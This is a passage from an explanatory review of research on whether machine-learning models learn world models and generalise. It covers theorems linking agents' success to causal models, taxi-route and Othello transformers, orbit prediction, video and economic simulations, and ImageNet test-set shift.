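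The converse also holds. Anyone with the correct causal model can work out the best policy for every such shift, and for any other utility that depends on the same variables. If the model's probabilities are slightly wrong, the regret is at most proportional to the error. But a system that contains the model may not use it this way. The maze agent described earlier had usable information about the cheese and still sometimes went to the corner.

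Even with unlimited photographs and diagnoses, we would learn only how often each appearance goes with cancer, which is generally not enough to show whether the disease causes the appearance or the reverse. The direction matters under an intervention, because curing the disease changes the lesion's appearance but painting the lesion red doesn't cause the disease. So no method can guarantee good decisions under both kinds of shift without further assumptions or other data, such as unlabelled photographs taken after the shift.

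### Betting on ten attempts

Richens and Everitt's theorem does not cover agents whose actions change their surroundings. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) reports that Ceriscioli and Mohan have since extended it to some such agents. In *General agents contain world models* (2025), Richens, Abel and colleagues keep the environment the same and vary the goals instead.

They assume that the environment has a finite number of states, that the agent can fully observe them and get from any state to any other, and that it has at least two actions. Taking action a in state s leads to state s′ with a fixed probability P. A world model here is an estimate of all these transition probabilities, so it has to describe how the world changes and not only its current state.

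A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, or a choice between several sequences, and its depth is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. For every goal of depth up to n, the agent's chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best achievable chance, where δ is a failure rate relative to the best possible agent.

The proof gives the agent a choice of bets. Suppose that pulling a lever opens a door with a probability of 0.7. The agent has to pull the lever ten times, but first it must choose between betting that the door will open at most r times and betting that it will open more often. It signals its choice with its first action. The chances of winning are:

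| r | "At most r" wins | "More than r" wins | Better bet |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15% | 85% | more than r |
| 6 | 35% | 65% | more than r |
| 7 | 62% | 38% | at most r |
| 8 | 85% | 15% | at most r |

A competent agent therefore switches bets between r = 6 and r = 7. Someone who didn't know how reliable the lever was could infer from the switch that the probability was between about 0.65 and 0.74. With 100 pulls and a switch between 69 and 70, the range narrows to between 0.694 and 0.704.

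The agent doesn't have to be perfect. At a failure rate of 0.3, it would still have to switch in the same place, because at both r = 6 and r = 7 the worse bet is too much worse for it to choose. At a failure rate of 0.5, it could first choose "at most r" at 6, 7 or 8, so the switch would be less informative.

Repeating this for every state, action and outcome gives an estimate P̂ of each transition probability. For any n above 1, Richens and colleagues prove that

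|P̂ − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))].

When δ is small and n is large, the error shrinks roughly as δ/√n + 1/n. Ten pulls of the lever make a goal of depth 21, since each pull counts as two sub-goals and the initial signal as one. For a perfect agent and P = 0.7, the error bound is about 0.145 at that depth. At depth 2,001 it is 0.014, and it rises only to 0.020 if the agent succeeds half as often as the best possible one. So even an agent that is fairly unreliable at very long tasks must have learned accurate probabilities.

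However, it need not represent rare events accurately. If an outcome has a probability of 0.001, the error bound for a perfect agent at depth 21 is about 0.01, ten times that probability.

The theorem does not apply to agents that plan only one step ahead. Suppose an agent wants a door to open immediately and can press one of two buttons. It should press the left button if the left works 90% of the time and the right 80%, but also if the figures are 20% and 10%. It needs to know which button works more often, but not how often either works. Richens and colleagues prove that even perfect choices on one-step goals place no limits on any individual transition probability.

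The good regulator theorem of 1970, which people often take to mean that anything that controls a system well must contain a model of it, has the same difficulty. Richens and colleagues point out that the "model" in that theorem could be a policy that takes the same action in every state.

Success at many goals in one environment is also weaker evidence than success under many shifts. Suppose an agent always sees the air pressure and a barometer reading together. It could predict how both will change, and plan well, without knowing which causes the other. It would need to know that only if someone tampered with the barometer. Richens and colleagues conclude that adapting to new environments requires strictly more causal knowledge than achieving new goals in a familiar one.

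### From the theorems to real systems

No real test comes close to covering all the shifts in Richens and Everitt's theorem. A yes-or-no variable allows four local interventions (leaving it alone, fixing it at yes, fixing it at no, or swapping the two), so ten such variables allow about a million combinations, before counting mixtures of them. Some of the variables may also be unmeasured. A skin classifier could pass tests with altered rulers, skin tones and dark rings, and still rely on the coloured patches.

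Passing a few tests is still some evidence that a model has captured the world. Richens and Everitt expect agents that handle fewer shifts to have learned some causal facts, though not the whole causal model. If a cancer classifier stays accurate wherever rulers appear in its images, it isn't treating a ruler as a sign of disease. But that is little evidence that it can recognise cancer when the lighting or the camera changes.

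The proof of the second theorem uses only the bets, so the agent doesn't have to be good at every possible goal. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) relaxes the requirement further, to good average performance on a set of diagnostic goals. It also notes that transition probabilities are not enough to answer counterfactual questions, such as whether a patient who died would have survived with a different treatment.

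Richens and colleagues tested a simplified version of their procedure in random environments with 20 states and five actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so the theorem's guarantee didn't apply to them. With goals up to a depth setting of 50, the average error in the recovered probabilities was still only 0.157 for agents trained on 500 steps of experience and 0.034 for those trained on 10,000. These agents worked by learning an explicit model and planning with it, so the experiment shows that the procedure can recover an existing model. It doesn't test whether agents built without a model acquire one.

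Real environments also break the theorems' assumptions. A doctor or a household robot can't observe everything relevant, and the rules may change over time. Both theorems also assume that the agent knows which shift or goal it faces. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* considers agents that have to infer this from experience and so must hold the information somewhere in their memory.

Perhaps the most important limit is that both theorems show an agent "contains" a model only in the sense that someone else could reconstruct one from its behaviour. Suppose an enormous table lists the right action for every goal and situation in a small world. We could use the bets to extract accurate transition probabilities from the table, although it doesn't record them separately or use them to choose actions. Like the earlier tic-tac-toe table, it hardly qualifies as a world model. Richens and colleagues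 accept that their theorem doesn't show how an agent uses the model, or whether the agent plans with it.

One could reply that no network is large enough to store such a table for a complicated world, so a network that did well enough would need something more compact. This is plausible, but it depends on claims about size and efficiency that the theorems don't prove. Researchers can investigate it more directly with experiments on the internal workings of trained networks.

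### Must the structure match?

Rocha, Dutra and colleagues (2026), in *Exactness at Inference*, make the stronger claim that a system generalises to an input outside its training distribution only if the representation it uses for that input is "structurally equivalent" to the mechanism that generated the data. This means that the representation's parts and operations correspond to those of the mechanism, and that the correspondence preserves the mechanism's relations for every permitted input. An approximation that merely fits the training data doesn't qualify, however small its error on that data.

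Their simplest evidence comes from ReLU networks, a common type whose output is made of straight pieces. A network trained on x² between −3 and 3 can follow the curve closely inside that range by joining many short pieces. Outside it, the last piece continues in a straight line. If that piece has the slope of the curve at 3, the network predicts 27 instead of 36 at x = 6, and 591 instead of 10,000 at x = 100. The same kind of network trained on |x|, which consists of two straight lines, can extrapolate with almost no error as long as the training data include the bend.

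Rocha and colleagues take this contrast to suggest that the failure comes from limits on what the network can represent. They argue that networks would fail more uniformly if the cause were a general lack of data or size. They also distinguish being able to represent the right function from having the data to learn it. A ReLU network can represent a sawtooth with 50 teeth, but it won't learn all 50 from training on three.

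They add an argument about chains of reasoning. Suppose each step in a chain introduces an error of up to 0.0001 and can double any error it receives. After 20 steps, the bound on the total error is about 105. If the steps are exact, the error stays at zero. This might explain why some systems handle single steps very well but fail on long problems, although an upper bound doesn't show that errors will grow that much.

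The criterion is, in the paper's words, "not a theorem", and there are several reasons to doubt it. The first is that generalisation comes in degrees. At x = 3.5, just outside the training range, the straight-line prediction is 12 and the right answer is 12.25. Most people would call this successful generalisation over a short distance, even though the network's structure doesn't match the curve. The sparse-feature theorem likewise guarantees low error on some new distributions without requiring a perfect rule, and Richens and Everitt's results link approximate success to an approximate model.

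Rocha and colleagues could answer that their concern is exactness, not accuracy. They say that a high score on new data would not refute the criterion. A fitted system would refute it, for example, if it agreed exactly with a mechanism it could not represent in straight pieces, even on shifts chosen to make it fail. But if only perfect agreement counts, the criterion is of little use for judging a skin classifier that is 95% accurate at every hospital.

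It is also unclear how closely the structures have to match. A program can multiply two whole numbers by repeated addition or by long multiplication, and both methods are right for every pair even though their steps differ. If structural equivalence requires the same steps, at least one of these methods will not be equivalent to the mechanism being modelled, despite always giving the right answer. If it requires only the same relation between inputs and outputs, the claim means little more than that a system is right everywhere only if it computes the right function.

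Another experiment in the paper shows that success can depend heavily on assumptions that people supply. Rocha and colleagues fitted several methods to 1,200 points from sin(x² + y²) within a narrow ring, then tested them further from the centre. Neural networks did badly. A search through mathematical formulas found the right one. Given that formula's repeating pattern, the training data already determined the answers at 56% of the distant points, and on those points the search was accurate to about 16 decimal places. But sine was among the operations available to the search, and when the researchers removed it, the search returned a wrong formula. Having sine available gave the search the same advantage that sine and cosine inputs gave a network in an earlier experiment. Even the answers at those 56% of points depend on the formula being right.

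The evidence from puzzles is mixed too. In the ARC-AGI benchmark, a solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out how each pair is related and applies the same change to a new grid. Rocha and colleagues acknowledge that systems that predict the new grid directly, without writing down a rule, have achieved the best reported results on its private test set. They also cite Li and colleagues (not the team that defined world models earlier), who compared direct prediction with systems that write a program and run it, training both on the same problems with the same architecture. The program-writing systems were better at precise calculations and at combining several ideas, while direct prediction was better at fuzzier visual concepts. Rocha and colleagues see this as support for their criterion, because exact rules helped where precision mattered. But the direct predictors also solved new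 puzzles, using the kind of fitted approximation that the criterion rules out.

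## What do models learn in small worlds whose rules are known?

When a model fails on real data, it is often unclear how unfamiliar the data were or what the right rule would have been. In a simulated world, researchers write the rules, so they know the correct answer to any question about that world, and they generate the training data, so they know exactly what a model has never seen. They can also check that a test is fair by confirming that a simple method passes it when given the true state of the world. The artificial language of a's and b's was a tiny example. Simulated street maps, board games, solar systems and economies give a model more to learn but are still far simpler than the real world.

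### Taxi routes through Manhattan

In *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model*, Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) represented Manhattan as a network of 4,580 intersections joined by 9,846 streets. They wrote each taxi ride as an origin, a destination and a list of compass directions, and trained transformers from scratch to predict the next direction without access to the map.

Each model learned from 2.9 million shortest paths, 31 million "noisy" shortest paths, or 91 million random walks. For the noisy paths, the researchers randomly changed the lengths of the streets to imitate traffic. Given origin-destination pairs that were not in the training data, all three kinds of model produced valid routes 96% to 99% of the time. The model trained on shortest paths found the shortest route in 97% of cases.

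Choosing legal moves can be easy, so doing it well does not by itself show that these models had learned the map. Vafa and colleagues give the example of a game like Connect Four, played on a board with seven columns and 1,000 rows until every space is full. A program that ignores the board and picks a column at random will almost always make a legal move, because columns are hardly ever full.

They therefore designed two stricter tests. The compression test uses two routes that reach the same intersection and have the same final destination. The same continuations are legal after both routes, so a model with the right map should accept the same ones after both. The distinction test uses routes that lead to different situations, and measures how well the model identifies continuations that are legal after one route but not the other. Recall is the share of these continuations that the model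 identifies, and precision is the share of the continuations it identifies that really are legal after only that route.

They also tested the models with detours. At each turn, with a fixed probability, they replaced the model's chosen direction with another legal one, always leaving enough moves to reach the destination.

| Training routes | Legal next turn | Compression | Distinction (precision / recall) | Valid routes, 1% detours | 10% detours | 75% detours |
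|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 100% | 10% | 35% / 20% | 69% | 8% | 0% |
| Noisy shortest paths | 100% | 5% | 37% / 24% | 52% | 3% | 0% |
| Random walks | 100% | 50% | 99% / 100% | 99% | 100% | 74% |

The result in the first row is worse than it looks, because the model seems to have rarely recovered from even one detour. The shortest paths in the training data average just under 40 moves, so at a detour rate of 1% about a third of routes would include a detour, and roughly that share failed. Shortest paths never contain a wrong turn, so the training data never showed the model what to do after one. More data of the same sort did not help, since the noisy paths gave a larger model 14 times as much text, with no better results. The random walks were more varied, but they also supplied the most data.

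A model that is nearly right can easily fail the compression test. The test samples 30 continuations, and a model fails if it rejects any of them after the second route. If its errors were independent, a model that handled 98% of continuations correctly would pass only about 55% of the time. The random-walk model's score of 50% may therefore result from fairly rare mistakes.

But Vafa and colleagues also tried to draw the map that each model's routes implied. They used real streets wherever possible and added a new one only when a route required it. Even for the random-walk model, the resulting map had streets labelled north-west that ran east, and others that could exist only as flyovers. When they put random errors into correct routes at the same rate as the model's errors, the map was much closer to the real one. They concluded that the models were very far from recovering the street map.

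### Reading a board from a network's activity

One could instead look for the map inside the network. The best-known work of this kind uses Othello, a game in which two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board and flip any opposing discs they trap. In *Emergent World Representations* (2022), researchers trained a small language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves. It learned to produce legal moves without seeing a board.

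The researchers used a method called probing to find out whether the network kept track of the board. They recorded its internal activity during many games and trained a much smaller model, the probe, to predict the contents of each square from that activity alone. The probe worked well across the whole board. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) compares this to hearing a bird call out legal moves while you play, then finding two kinds of seeds laid out in a grid that matches your board.

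A successful probe shows that the information is present in some form. But the activity also contains a record of the moves, and a sufficiently powerful probe could work out the board from that record itself. Simpler probes and comparison with an untrained network reduce this risk. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) used linear probes, which could only add up weighted activity, and included a network with random weights among its baselines.

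A probe can also fail because it looks for the wrong features. The original researchers got much better results with non-linear probes than with linear ones, which suggested that the network stored the board in a complicated way. The later work found that linear probes do well if they look for "mine", "yours" and "empty" instead of black, white and empty, which makes sense for a network that predicts both players' moves in turn. *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports that a linear probe succeeds even on an Othello model with a single layer.

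Even if a probe can accurately read the board from Othello-GPT's internal activity, that doesn't show that the network uses this information. To test this, the researchers changed the activity to match a slightly different board, and the network's predictions shifted towards the moves that would be legal on that board. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (2024) takes such interventions as confirmation that the board representation plays a causal role. The shift is good evidence that Othello-GPT doesn't rely only on surface patterns in the lists of moves.

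A network may not cope with unusual games even if the board can be read from it. The original project trained two Othello models, one on championship games and one on randomly generated games. Vafa and colleagues report that both did similarly well at producing legal moves and on a probe of the board. But the model trained on random games scored 98% on the compression test, while the championship model scored 0%. When they replaced 10% of moves with other legal ones, the random-game model still completed a legal game 97% of the time, compared with 5% for the championship model.

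### The map inside the taxi model

Beckmann and colleagues applied the same methods to the taxi model trained on random walks, and found that it had a good map after all. They averaged the network's activity over many visits to each intersection to get its characteristic pattern. On new rides, these patterns identified 99.6% of the intersections with at least 90% accuracy. The network also used the patterns to choose its moves. In 200 test cases, the team replaced the pattern for the taxi's current position with the pattern for another intersection next to the destination. The model then chose the right move for the new position 93% of the time, compared with 8% when the team used the patterns of random intersections and 0% without the edit.

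The network also represented the streets, though less perfectly. When the team inserted the pattern for an intersection and then gave the network a move, the pattern for the correct next intersection grew the most for 77% of streets.

A network with a good map could still produce routes that imply a strange one if it lost track of the taxi's position. Beckmann and colleagues attribute the errors to this. The network stores more than 4,500 intersections as overlapping patterns, and in unfamiliar situations the signal for the current position weakens. Another intersection's pattern can then become the strongest, and the network may output a move that is legal at that intersection but not at the taxi's actual position. In the map-drawing test, origins and destinations were typically 32 moves apart, compared with nine in the training rides, so the test was out of distribution. However, Vafa and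 colleagues got similar maps from pairs sampled as in training, so distance may not fully explain the errors.

Continually strengthening the signal for the correct position raised the share of rides with no illegal move from 91.5% to 97.3%. In a test with hostile detours, successful rides rose from 63% to 72%. These gains support the explanation that a weak position signal causes failures, but it may not account for all of them, since 28% of the rides with detours still failed.

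The verdict on the shortest-path model looks sounder. By the same measure, only 12.7% of its intersections were identifiable, although it did represent the direction of the destination internally. Vafa and colleagues' own probe had located the taxi in 91% of examples for this model, but it used a different method and averaged over examples, which gives more weight to busy intersections. Both models scored nearly perfectly on legal turns and sometimes behaved as if they had a bad map, but only the shortest-path model actually lacked a good one.

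### Orbits and the inductive bias probe

Early in the seventeenth century, Johannes Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, which was enough to predict their positions very accurately. Isaac Newton later explained the ellipses with a law of gravity that also applies to many other problems. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) tests whether a transformer that predicts orbits also learns the law that explains them.

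A transformer with 109 million parameters learned to predict planets' next positions from their earlier ones. Its training data came from 10 million simulated solar systems, each with up to ten planets, with positions recorded at regular intervals. On new solar systems, its predictions explained more than 99.99% of the variation. Its average squared error one step ahead was about 6,000 times smaller than that of a rule that repeats the planet's last position.

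Their test for a world model is based on how a model learns a new task. If a model has learned that orbits depend on positions, velocities and masses, it should find it natural to learn other quantities that depend on these. So the "inductive bias probe" fine-tunes copies of the model on many small, artificial tasks and examines how each copy extends what it has learned to other inputs. (Unlike the probes above, it doesn't examine the network's internal activity.)

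The idea is easiest to see in a much simpler world that they also used, in which a counter moves left or right along a line of five positions, or stays where it is. Starting from the left end, "right, stay" and "stay, right" both end at the second position. The researchers label each position 0 or 1 at random, fine-tune a copy of the model on 100 labelled sequences, and repeat this with 100 different labellings. A model that thinks in terms of position should give "right, stay" and "stay, right" the same label every time, even if it has seen the label for only one of them. Two measures summarise the results:

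R-IB = E[same(x, x′) | φ(x) = φ(x′)]

D-IB = 1 − E[same(x, x′) | φ(x) ≠ φ(x′)].

Here φ(x) is the true state that sequence x leads to, and same(x, x′) is 1 if a fine-tuned copy gives x and x′ the same label, and 0 otherwise. The averages cover many pairs of sequences and all the artificial tasks. R-IB measures whether the model gives the same label to sequences that lead to the same state, and D-IB measures whether it distinguishes between different states. A model that gave everything the same label would have a perfect R-IB but wouldn't distinguish between any states. Vafa and colleagues rescale both measures so that 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative.

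Orbits have a continuous range of states, so the researchers used a graded version of the test. They fine-tuned 100 copies of the transformer on quantities calculated from the planets' states, then compared the copies' predictions with those of an oracle, a simple model that received the true states. When the oracle's predictions for two orbits were similar, the transformer's should have been similar too. Often they weren't, and the transformer also made similar predictions for orbits in very different states.

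They then fine-tuned the transformer to predict gravitational force. By Newton's law, the force is

F = G · m₁m₂/r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its sun, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. With the true forces for 1% of the points in our own solar system, the transformer's predictions for the rest were poor. The researchers also fine-tuned it on the strength of the force in thousands of simulated systems, and used a program that searches for formulas to find the law that best described its predictions. They did this on five samples and got five different formulas, none of them close to Newton's. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), in which distance plays no part. The same search on an oracle's predictions found the correct law all five times.

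Vafa and colleagues conclude that the transformer behaves as if it builds a different law for each sample. It is safer to conclude only that its predictions don't follow Newton's law. All five samples came from the same fine-tuned model, and a formula search always returns a formula, so if the predictions were simply inaccurate, the search could easily return a different strange formula for each sample.

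Another, physical objection is that a planet's mass has almost no effect on its own path around a much heavier sun, so a model could hardly infer the mass from the orbits in the training data, even though the force depends on it. The researchers partly allowed for this by including two force values from every test system in the fine-tuning data. More convincingly, they repeated the experiment with pairs of bodies of similar mass, whose motion does depend on both masses. The transformer still did badly, and the formula was F ∝ m₁/eʳ.

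### Kepler, Newton and the length of the context

In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) traced much of the failure to how the transformer received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated every bin as a separate word. The network starts with a random list of numbers for each word, so it has to learn from the data that bin 3,500 is next to bin 3,501.

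Liu and colleagues examined the released model and found that it had only partly done so. They looked for the linear combination of each bin's numbers that best matched its true coordinate. The fit had an R² of about 0.86, where 1 would be a perfect match and an untrained network would score about 0. The network could tell roughly where a planet was, but a circular orbit became a blurred cloud of points. Without accurate positions, it could not calculate accurate distances, and so could not calculate the force. (The network might have stored positions in some non-linear way that this method would miss.)

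Experiments on simple waves showed that fewer bins or more data improved the fit. According to the formula for small models, doubling the number of bins requires a little more than twice as much data to get an equally good map. The gains from extra data slowed at larger scales, so using fewer bins worked better.

A simpler solution is to give the network the coordinates as ordinary numbers. Vafa and colleagues had tried this, but it worked less well. Liu and colleagues explain that small errors build up when a model predicts from its own earlier predictions, until the predicted planet flies off or falls into the sun. They added random noise to the past positions during training, which taught the network to cope with such errors. Ordinary numbers then worked better than bins for every amount of data tested.

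The network now predicted orbits well, but it still didn't use Newton's approach. That depended on the context length, the number of past positions it could see. Liu and colleagues used linear probes to look for the force in its activity, and also for the quantities that define an ellipse, such as its length and width:

| Past positions available | Fit for force (R²) | Fit for ellipse (R²) |
|---|---|---|
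| 2 | 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | 0.998 |

With 100 positions, a network can fit an ellipse to the path so far and continue the curve, as Kepler would have done. With two, the natural method is Newton's. For a short time step Δt, the next position is approximately

r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t) · Δt²,

where a is the acceleration, or force per unit of mass. The last two positions supply the first two terms, and the network has to work out the third.

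The networks with longer contexts predicted orbits more accurately, because fitting a whole curve is less sensitive to noise. Anyone who picked the network with the lowest error on familiar orbits would therefore have picked Kepler's approach. Both approaches describe the training data correctly. But if, for example, a spacecraft fired its engine halfway round, the ellipse would no longer apply, while someone using Newton's method could add the engine's thrust to the force.

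We don't know whether the Newton-like network could do this. Liu and colleagues speculate that mechanism is linked to success in radically new situations. Their evidence consists of linear probes, which show that the force can be read from the network but not that the network would apply it to a new task, as the inductive bias probe requires. They also used a simplified world, in which every sun had the same mass and the force on a unit of mass depended only on position.

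So the orbit study shows that one transformer, trained in one way, did not learn Newtonian mechanics, not that transformers in general cannot. The reply doesn't show that transformers will find the right laws if left alone. Liu and colleagues chose a context of two because they already knew that Newton's equation needs only two positions. That choice gave the model a hint, though a much weaker one than the sine and cosine inputs in the earlier extrapolation experiment.

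The weakness also appears in networks other than transformers. Vafa and colleagues applied their probe to five types of network. In the world with five positions, every network always chose legal moves, but the transformer scored 0.48 for respecting the state and 0.68 for distinguishing between states, compared with 0.78 and 0.92 for an LSTM. On Othello, none of the five did well on both measures.

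The Othello results are hard to interpret, however. Training on Othello games left the transformer's R-IB at about 0.70 and lowered its D-IB from 0.84 to 0.62, as if it had learned nothing useful about the board. But after fine-tuning to judge which colour had more discs, it reached 96% accuracy, compared with 75% for an untrained transformer, so some knowledge of the board must have carried over.

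Part of the explanation may be that the networks group boards by their legal moves. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned a network to draw the board, it often drew a wrong board that had the same legal moves as the right one. They take this to suggest that the network had recovered only as much of the board as it needed. Beckmann and colleagues found a similar grouping in the random-walk taxi model, where intersections with the same legal moves had similar patterns. That model also had an accurate map, and the grouping even helped, because a taxi that lost its place would often still make a legal move. Grouping states by their legal moves therefore does not by itself show that a network lacks a world model.

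### Moving shapes and economic shocks

The taxi and orbit studies tested whether models could use what they had learned for a different task. Other studies keep the task the same and change the inputs. *How Far is Video Generation from World Model* (Kang, Yue and colleagues, 2024) trained video generators on simulated clips of simple shapes moving and colliding under classical mechanics. It then tested them on motion like that in the training clips, on familiar elements in new combinations, and on motion outside the training range.

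The generators were essentially perfect in the first situation. In the second, they improved measurably with more data and larger models. In the third, they failed, even when made larger. The second result matters because most new situations in ordinary life are new combinations of familiar things. A model that handled those well could be very useful without having found the underlying law.

Kang and colleagues also found that when the generators went wrong, they seemed to copy the closest training example instead of applying a general rule. The match depended most on colour, followed by size, velocity and shape. Velocity ranked only third, although it largely determines an object's path. Colour has no effect on how an object moves, so a model that had learned mechanics would ignore it when predicting a path.

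An economic simulation shows that a model can also fail without any misleading feature. In *DSGE as a Structured World Model*, Xu (2026) used the kind of mathematical model that central banks use to study how an economy responds to shocks and policies. The simplest version has 11 variables, such as output, wages and investment. Xu trained several types of model to predict the variables' next values from their current values and the next shock. Errors are measured in standard deviations of the familiar data.

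On familiar data, the errors were between about 0.004 and 0.08. Xu then made the shocks five times as large or changed the government's spending policy. He also trained the same types of model on an equally large but more varied data set that included large shocks and other policies:

| Model | Large shocks | New policy | Large shocks, varied training | New policy, varied training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
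| Linear | 0.25 | 0.69 | 0.41 | 0.02 |
| Simple neural network | 0.38 | 1.18 | 0.39 | 0.06 |
| LSTM | 3.44 | 2.78 | 1.40 | 0.11 |
| Transformer | 3.82 | 2.91 | 1.50 | 0.30 |

An error of 3.8 is very large. If the economy responds roughly in proportion to shocks, shocks five times as large produce swings about five times as large, so always predicting the average would give an error of about 5, only a little worse than the transformer's.

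The same thing happened when Xu simulated a 230-variable version of the European Central Bank's model with purely linear rules. The LSTM and the transformer failed to extrapolate the linear relationships, with errors of about 3.4 and 3.5, compared with 0.33 for a linear model. The linear model did well because its assumption of linearity was correct. In another economy with more strongly curved relationships, its error under large shocks was nearly 2.

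In three of the simulated economies, a new policy kept conditions close to the range in the training data, and errors stayed below 0.3. In three others, it led to new conditions, for instance by permanently raising unemployment, and errors ranged from 3.3 to almost 19. The size of the errors seems to have depended mostly on whether conditions under the new policy were in the support of the training data, rather than on whether the policy had changed.

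Training on more varied data greatly reduced the errors under new policies. But that data covered the same range of policies as the test, so the improvement does not show that the models learned to extrapolate, as Xu acknowledges. He also warns that he tuned the models only modestly and did not try all the standard ways of making them more robust, so the results do not prove a fundamental limit.

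### From small models to large ones

Most of these models were small by current standards, and each learned from one narrow kind of data, so it is uncertain how much they can tell us about large general-purpose models. The orbit transformer was trained only on coordinates, whereas a large language model's training data include physics textbooks, and it can state Newton's law. The strongest lesson from the taxi and Othello studies is that varied training data lead to more robust models. This could even favour large models, since their data are far more varied.

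But a model may know a law and not apply it where it is relevant. Vafa and colleagues gave three language models (OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, all since superseded) the positions of a planet at 450 times and the force on it at ten of those times. They asked the models to fill in the remaining numbers without saying that they were forces. Most of the predictions were poor. The experiment used only five solar systems and the models were not fine-tuned, so it isn't directly comparable with the orbit study.

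The 2024 study tested older language models on puzzles about where three people were sitting. GPT-4 solved every puzzle that had a complete set of clues. Yet when Vafa and colleagues gave it two sets of clues that left the same seating arrangements possible, it accepted the same further statements after both in only 21% of cases. So the gap between solving a task and keeping consistent track of its state is not limited to small models trained from scratch, though this result is weak evidence about today's models.

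Large video generators show some of the weaknesses that Kang and colleagues found. *Apple-π* (2026) tested video models on motion governed by single physical laws and by several in succession. The models generally did worse when the result of one law was the starting point for the next, and worse on real scenes than on simulated ones, even though the same laws applied.

Peddi, Shanmugam and colleagues (2026), in *Dreaming in Distribution*, collected 1,487 clips of real accidents and cut each one at the moment the accident became unavoidable. They then had large pretrained generators continue the clips. Without guidance, the generators tended to return the scene to a routine action, so a child who had begun to stumble might keep running. Their continuations were closer to the real events when they were given a description of what was about to go wrong, written by another AI system from the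 opening of the clip. This suggests that the generators could depict the accidents but often did not infer them from what they saw.

It is harder to tell whether the accidents were new to these generators, because videos of people falling over are common online and the developers have not disclosed their training data. Peddi and colleagues therefore use "out of distribution" only to mean a departure from routine, and do not claim that the training data contained nothing similar.

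## Does accuracy on familiar data predict accuracy on unfamiliar data?

When researchers compare many image classifiers, the ones that are most accurate on familiar pictures are usually the most accurate on unfamiliar ones too. In some cases, a classifier's accuracy on familiar pictures predicts its accuracy on unfamiliar ones almost exactly.

### A second test set for ImageNet

Throughout the 2010s, developers compared image classifiers on the same test images from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They often adjusted their models to score better on these images, so some of the apparent progress might not have carried over to other photographs. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues checked this in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) by building a new test set of 10,000 images. They took photographs from the same website as the originals (Flickr) and roughly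 the same years, and gave paid labellers the original instructions. They also collected 2,000 new images for CIFAR-10, the set of small photographs used in the bias-variance experiments.

Every model did worse on the new images, by about 11 to 14 percentage points on ImageNet and 3 to 15 on CIFAR-10:

| Model | Original test | New test |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, best model | 82.9% | 72.2% |
| ImageNet, AlexNet (an early neural network) | 56.5% | 44.0% |
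| CIFAR-10, best model | 98.4% | 95.5% |
| CIFAR-10, a method that predates modern networks | 85.6% | 73.1% |

Yet the ranking of the models hardly changed, and a straight line fits each set of results well (in percentages):

ImageNet: new accuracy ≈ 1.11 × original accuracy − 20.2

CIFAR-10: new accuracy ≈ 1.69 × original accuracy − 72.7.

Chance can't explain the drop, because with 10,000 images it accounts for only about one point either way. Overfitting to the old test images probably doesn't explain it either. Later models came out of more rounds of adjustment, so overfitting should have hurt them most, but they lost less than earlier ones. Recht and colleagues concluded that the new images were slightly harder. When they kept only the easiest of the photographs they had collected, the models almost regained their original scores.

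The new CIFAR-10 images are harder for the models. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) reports that people do about equally well on the old and new images. So the original test ranked the models well but poorly predicted how accurate any of them would be on almost identical data.

### Accuracy on the line

Miller and colleagues checked whether the pattern holds beyond rebuilt test sets. They trained more than 3,000 models, from simple nearest-neighbour methods to the latest neural networks. They plotted each model as a point, with its accuracy on familiar data on one axis and its accuracy on unfamiliar data on the other.

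They also stretched the axes with the probit function, Φ⁻¹, the inverse of the cumulative normal distribution. It turns an accuracy of 50% into 0, 84% into 1 and 97.7% into 2. The step from 84% to 97.7% therefore takes as much space as the step from 50% to 84%, which stops the best models from crowding together. The trends were much straighter on this scale.

Some of the data came from WILDS, a collection of tasks based on shifts that occur in practice. In its satellite task, models learn to classify images from 2002 to 2013 and face images from 2016 to 2018. In its wildlife task, they identify animals in pictures from automatic cameras, then face pictures from cameras in new places. An R² of 1 would mean that all the points lie exactly on a line:

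| Training data | Unfamiliar test | R² | Models |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | rebuilt test set | 0.995 | 1,060 |
| CIFAR-10 | same categories, pictures from ImageNet | 0.991 | 949 |
| CIFAR-10 | artificial fog | 0.990 | 790 |
| ImageNet | rebuilt test set | 0.996 | 219 |
| Satellite images | later years | 0.984 | 162 |
| Wildlife, networks pretrained on ImageNet | new cameras | 0.881 | 66 |
| Wildlife, models trained from scratch | new cameras | 0.536 | 63 |

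Where this was tested, changing a model's size, training time or amount of familiar training data moved it along the line relating the two accuracies, but not off it. Bounds like Ben-David and colleagues' can't explain this regularity. They show that the two accuracies must be similar if the distributions are similar, but here the accuracies often differed greatly and one still predicted the other.

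Accuracy on familiar data does not always predict accuracy on unfamiliar data. In Camelyon17, another WILDS task, models look for tumours in images of tissue from several hospitals. Models with 95% accuracy on familiar hospitals ranged from about 50% (no better than guessing) to 95% at a new one, and averaging each model over ten training runs did not remove the spread. This is the underspecification that D'Amour and colleagues had described. Part of the spread may arise because images from the same slide are very similar, so the test contains fewer independent examples than images.

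The trend was also weak when Miller and colleagues added random noise to each pixel of the CIFAR-10 test images, with an R² of 0.44. The R² rose to 0.93 when the noise had the same correlations between pixels as the photographs. A simple theory had led them to expect this difference.

### Why the points might form a line

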